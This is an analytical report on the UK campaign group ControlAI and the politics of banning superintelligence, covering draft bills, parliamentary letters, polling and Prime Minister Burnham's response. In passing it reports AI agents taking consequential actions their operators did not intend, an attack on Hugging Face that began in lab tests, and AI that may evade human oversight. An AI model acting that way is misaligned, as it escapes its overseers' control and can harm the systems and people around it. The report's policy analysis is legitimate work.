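On 18 March Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, known as NC12, which ControlAI helped to draft. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as widespread disruption to critical infrastructure or serious damage to national security. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including superintelligence.

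According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that could, acting on its own, endanger national security, escape human control and destabilise relations between countries. In July Sobel urged the Lords to take up the amendment that autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it. He also acknowledged that a British minister could not use it to switch off a model running in an American data centre, and would have to notice the emergency in time.

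ControlAI had meanwhile written a full ban with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It also presented a draft bill to Downing Street. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

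ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by May, shows how the ban is meant to work. Its definition differs by one word from the September bill's, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, though other clauses may have changed more.

The draft defines superintelligence by its effects, whereas FLI compares AI with human intelligence. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security by neutralising, displacing, circumventing, subverting or rendering ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would not have to decide how intelligent a system is. But a narrow hacking tool might qualify if it could disable enough police or military computers. Prosecutors would still struggle to show what an unfinished system could do, a problem critics also found in FLI's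 wording.

The draft deals with this by controlling three kinds of precursor, which inspectors could look for before anyone had built a superintelligence.

| Precursor | What it includes at first | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record their customers; all suppliers must report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without real human direction | Nobody may deliberately improve them, and developers must take precautions against improving them by accident |
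| Accelerants | AI systems that do AI research with little human approval | Banned outright |

It would be a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or to deploy or operate it. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would also order the destruction of the companies' models. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary safety code would be no defence to deliberate development.

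These rules would affect companies immediately. A court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence whenever someone's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. The prosecution would still have to show that the person had ignored the risk or taken it unreasonably. New models keep getting better at hacking. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI told MPs that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A British security firm that trained an AI to break into networks autonomously could commit an offence even if it only wanted to find weaknesses and fix them.

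Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would probably have to change how it works. The draft covers projects that do a substantial part of their technical or organisational work in Britain, even if the computers are abroad. AI could still help with research if a person approved its goals and methods before each important stage, but that would slow work that labs are increasingly automating.

The draft also requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on it every six months, and report to Parliament each year. A government could do all this without securing a treaty, but the case for the bill depends heavily on one, because companies could otherwise move the banned work overseas. ControlAI makes the same objection to bans on new data centres. Unlike FLI's 2025 statement, the draft sets no conditions for ending the ban.

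### The letter and the government's answer

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

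The government had already refused to back the bill, telling reporters it was not the right approach, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action on national security. On the date of the letter, Goldsmith, one of its signatories, also asked what ministers were discussing with other governments about superintelligence. The reply of 28 September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) repeated the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use and cited the AI Security Institute's work with its counterparts abroad, but did not mention a treaty.

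Regulating AI at the point of use is a poor answer to loss of control, though it makes sense for an AI that reads medical scans or assesses loans. In his statement the day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan described incidents, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself, in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. At least one of these, the attack on Hugging Face, began in a company's own tests, before any hospital or bank regulator would have had a role. The government's economic argument is better. Lloyd had told the Lords that Britain's resilience depends on staying competitive in AI, and a ban in one country would give up some of that competitiveness without stopping American or Chinese companies.

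Parliament listed the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November, but MPs probably never reached it. Private members' bills often run out of time, and Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, planned to call for binding regulation and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced the debate for the evening of 26 October, so the Commons presumably postponed it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reported that by the end of November Burnham was calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, which is not the ban the letter requested.

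### Regulation or a ban?

At Westminster, 93 members had signed the statement on regulation by May, and more than 70 signed the September letter backing a ban. Those are a little over 6% and about 5% of the roughly 1,400 to 1,500 members across both Houses.

The gap is smaller than one might expect, given how much more the letter asks for. The two groups only partly overlap. Butler, Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the Labour MP John McDonnell signed both, while the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter but was not on the May list. So at most about three quarters of the statement's Westminster signatories had gone on to support a ban, and probably somewhat fewer. The AI incidents over the summer, rather than ControlAI, may have persuaded some of them. Still, these lawmakers publicly asked the Prime Minister for a specific bill after his government had rejected it, which someone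 is much less likely to do by accident than sign the statement.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI is trying the same method abroad. In Canada, one member of staff met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, a faster pace than that of the three UK advisers combined. Miotti credits this work with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings at which he, Tegmark and Aguirre all testified. In Germany, one employee is at an earlier stage. In the US, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time adviser briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in over 90 congressional offices in nine months. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their own bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the ban would be permanent and that the bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.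 Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* puts the maximum sentence at 20 years. Critics say the ban is too broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In September, Pinsent Masons gave the bill little chance of passing because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress wanted faster AI development.

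## Judging whether the warnings work or backfire

A campaign like ControlAI's can win signatures, change what people think, change what governments do, or reduce the risk of extinction. Each is harder to achieve and measure than the one before, so there is plenty of evidence about signatures and almost none about extinction risk. Critics say the warnings could backfire, for example by convincing governments that they must build superintelligence before their rivals do.

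### Signatures

In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's UK campaign with eight others, on subjects from climate change to Palestine. They looked at how many people each campaign signed up, how long this took and how many staff it needed, and rated how much it asked of supporters and how new its issue was. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Both authors have ties to ControlAI, which had the chance to comment on a draft. But they published their figures, which support a more modest conclusion.

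Two of the eight campaigns are of little use as comparisons, because Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors. Three of the others are closer comparisons. The monthly rates below are calculated from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per month | Per month for each parliamentary staff member | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
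| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 | Signed the campaign statement |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 | 1.9 | Signed the campaign statement |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 | Backed a particular climate bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

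ControlAI won parliamentary supporters quickly, but the Big Ask did so faster, as did the People's Pledge if only Westminster is counted. Zero Hour may have won more parliamentary supporters than ControlAI per member of its parliamentary staff, but it also had about 75,000 registered supporters to press their MPs.

ControlAI did have a harder start than the other campaigns. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency, and polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk. lgonza also chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so ControlAI would probably compare better with a typical campaign.

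The weakest part of the comparison is its rating of what lawmakers agreed to do. lgonza rates both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as "high", and gives backing specific legislation as an example of a high-commitment request. Zero Hour's supporters backed specific legislation, but the signatories of ControlAI's statement did not commit to any particular law. The September letter supporting Alex Sobel's bill is a fairer match for Zero Hour's request, and it had just over 70 signatories.

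A large number of signatures can lead to a law. The British government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask began, and Parliament passed it two years later. ControlAI has been briefing parliamentarians for about two years, and the government has refused to back Sobel's bill. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was real when the Big Ask began.

Also, most of ControlAI's supporters do not decide policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department held 314 of the 530, or about five a week. Companies there outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one, and Google and its AI lab alone had more meetings than all the non-industry groups together. lgonza notes that the comparison is not like-for-like, because ControlAI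 concentrates on backbenchers. Still, a minister could hear from AI companies every day and from ControlAI's supporters occasionally.

### Public opinion

In US and British polls, most people support strict rules on AI. In the US poll that FLI released with its 2025 statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation, according to Hardin. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes too far because the 95% presumably includes people with no opinion and people who would be happy with fast development under light rules. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60% of adults favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans.

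FLI and ControlAI both paid for polls about policies they were campaigning for. Few people would say they want a technology that nobody can control, but some might answer differently if the question mentioned slower medical progress or a Chinese lead. Small changes in wording do affect survey results. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier American surveys and finds that, consistently, more people are concerned about AI than excited by it. But when a survey offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, a substantial share choose it.

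People can also support a ban without caring much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people surveyed in June 2025 ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including Britain and the US. In other polls, around 60% said they were worried about losing control of AI, and that share had barely moved in three years of prominent warnings. AI's low ranking may be out of date. Andy Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had grown as an issue since he became prime minister in July (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

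Randomised experiments are more useful than polls taken after a campaign, which cannot show what changed people's minds. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

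Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether these headlines made people care less about present harms, as many critics fear. They found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. It disappeared when they asked again with a larger sample. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. The results are good evidence about how an individual reader reacts, but a few headlines in an online survey are much weaker than years of campaigning, so they can't show much about a whole public debate.

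Extinction may still be a bad subject for a mass campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement, then rose in August 2025 when news stories covered a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

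Two of the lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk using the kind of message that did well. They assume that people who mobilise over jobs or children will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. ControlAI doubts this, because a government could satisfy those people by protecting children from chatbots without regulating superintelligence. FLI uses both approaches. In March 2026 it announced it would work with Florida's governor to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

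A talk at Harvard in March 2026 is closer to ControlAI's briefings. It covered the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was followed by a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 attendees answered the same survey before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

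The audience chose to come and was already worried, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, the result fits ControlAI's experience that newcomers are often receptive. It also suggests that they may be receptive because they have not yet heard the objections.

None of this directly measures lawmakers' views, which is why some researchers question them separately, as in the survey of US local officials. An MP can learn from a public poll that voters would tolerate a ban, and a campaign can use a message test to choose a leaflet. But neither can predict what an MP will do after an hour with an adviser, under pressure from a party whip. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. ControlAI's decision to approach lawmakers directly then makes sense, even if its message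 would fail in public advertising.

### Why Burnham changed his tone

The British government's position is one test of whether the campaign has changed policy. In late September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that "humans have to remain in control of this technology".

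He proposed four principles. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, perhaps from inside the labs. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not endorse a ban, and the announcement does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

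The campaign's best evidence of influence is the timing. On 11 September the MPs and peers who backed Sobel's bill asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Eleven days later, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his plan to do roughly that. But officials may already have been considering the idea, since eleven days is a short time to settle the main theme of a G20 presidency.

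In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham attributed the intervention to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with other leaders and the leading labs, including Anthropic. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One had hit Britain's benefits system three days earlier.

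Burnham's strongest evidence was the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). The Institute said it was highly uncertain, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. However, the letter is dated 29 November, and by the next afternoon the government was ready to announce a new Cabinet committee and four agreed principles. Burnham must have been planning something before the letter arrived, so it probably justified his decision more than it caused it.

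The labs seem to have mattered earlier. In the autumn, Burnham faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI threatening humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Two days before the Liaison Committee hearing, he spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. He told Byrne that people in the labs had said intervention was needed, because "even they are becoming worried that things are accelerating".

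The summer's incidents made such warnings easier to believe. After the attack on Hugging Face, a prime minister had a concrete reason, beyond theory, to take loss of control seriously. Security officials were already worried. In a January speech that ControlAI helped him prepare, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Lord Fairfax cited the head of MI5 on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

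Burnham's account does not rule out an indirect effect, because a prime minister would seldom credit a pressure group in public. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Sobel was among the MPs at the hearing. Two years of briefings had also given dozens of parliamentarians the language to ask about loss of control, and Burnham may have expected less ridicule for answering their questions. Byrne's committee had published a report with similar principles two weeks earlier.

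But the shift extended well beyond the places where ControlAI had much reach. Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Donald Trump, and ControlAI had only about one full-time adviser in the United States. The Institute and the labs shared Burnham's main worry, AI that improves itself without human direction. He asked for oversight of research on such AI, while ControlAI's draft law would ban much of it. The campaign probably made his statement a little easier to make, but he would probably have said something similar anyway.

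Extinction warnings may still have had a substantial effect, because some of the lab employees who influenced the debate were giving them too. The warning may be more persuasive from a scientist who builds AI and fears it than from an advocacy group that repeats what the scientist said.

### Has the risk fallen?

Nobody can directly measure the chance of human extinction from AI, so any claim that a campaign has reduced it depends on assuming that the campaign changed a policy, that the policy changed what companies do, and that this change made extinction less likely. No one has shown all three for ControlAI or FLI.

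Even a successful ban might not reduce the risk. If only Britain banned superintelligence, companies might move the work to a country with weaker oversight, and the risk could rise. Burnham's four principles don't meet ControlAI's demand, but they might still reduce the risk if independent experts inside a lab caught a dangerous system in time.

Companies' disclosures will be one early sign of whether the principles matter. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If developers still keep such evidence secret in a year, the principle of transparency will have achieved little.

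### Could the warnings do harm?

Some critics say that extinction warnings advertise AI, because a machine powerful enough to end humanity sounds worth owning. This view has some historical support. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the first people to warn of extinction, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, though Altman may have been partly teasing a critic. But few investors took AGI seriously when DeepMind and OpenAI were getting started. Today the companies advertise AI themselves, so one more briefing for an MP is unlikely to add much.

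The warnings could also speed up the race between countries if ministers remember that superintelligence would be powerful but forget that nobody could control it. Lord Markham's warning in January about North Korea and al-Qaeda is the kind of argument that could start a race. Campaigners reply that a country gains nothing by building a system that escapes its control. Burnham responded to the prospect of uncontrolled AI as they wanted, by seeking an international agreement, but Washington and Beijing might respond differently.

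The damage to credibility is easier to see, for example in the mockery that followed the 2023 pause letter. ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive before 2030, and if it does not, some lawmakers will feel misled even though "could" was accurate. But the word "extinction" did not stop lawmakers from signing ControlAI's statement. Real incidents in the summer of 2026 also made the warnings look less far-fetched, which protected campaigners from some of this criticism.

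So far the warnings have not split British politicians neatly by party. Sobel's amendment had sponsors from three parties. This breadth may help the campaign last. lgonza notes that the Conservative Environment Network, which is tied to one party, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after that party lost the 2024 election. The evidence from the US is less reassuring. Famous people on the left and right signed FLI's 2025 statement, but they are a poor guide to how ordinary voters will divide. The main bill to ban superintelligence comes from two politicians on the left, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and Republicans might come to oppose it for that reason alone.

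Critics also say that talk of extinction suits large technology companies, a view that Hoes and Gilardi trace to the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. On this view, such talk directs attention to imagined future systems and away from harm that companies could be made to pay for now, and it might also lead to expensive licences that only the biggest companies can afford. The campaigners' own policy doesn't fit this theory well, because a ban on superintelligence would hurt the largest labs most. The criticism applies more strongly to binding regulation, which is all ControlAI asks parliamentarians to endorse, since companies with hundreds of ministerial meetings could shape it to suit themselves.

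The British government's closeness to AI labs already gives grounds for concern. Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which could favour a few large labs over those that let anyone download their models. He had consulted some of those labs beforehand. In September Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what checks the government had made before it let Matt Clifford take a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. None of this shows that extinction warnings brought the government and labs closer, but a government that fears losing control of AI will need the labs' expertise and may become more dependent on them.

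It is harder to tell whether extinction talk distracts governments from AI's present harms than whether it distracts newspaper readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim of distraction, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, worked on EU policy for FLI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results for individuals but argues that they don't show how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

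Burnham's announcement contains evidence for both sides. The government committed another £500 million to a package that covers tests of frontier AI as well as cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so concern about future and present dangers grew together. But his four principles do not mention bias or lost jobs, the harms that many of these critics care about most.
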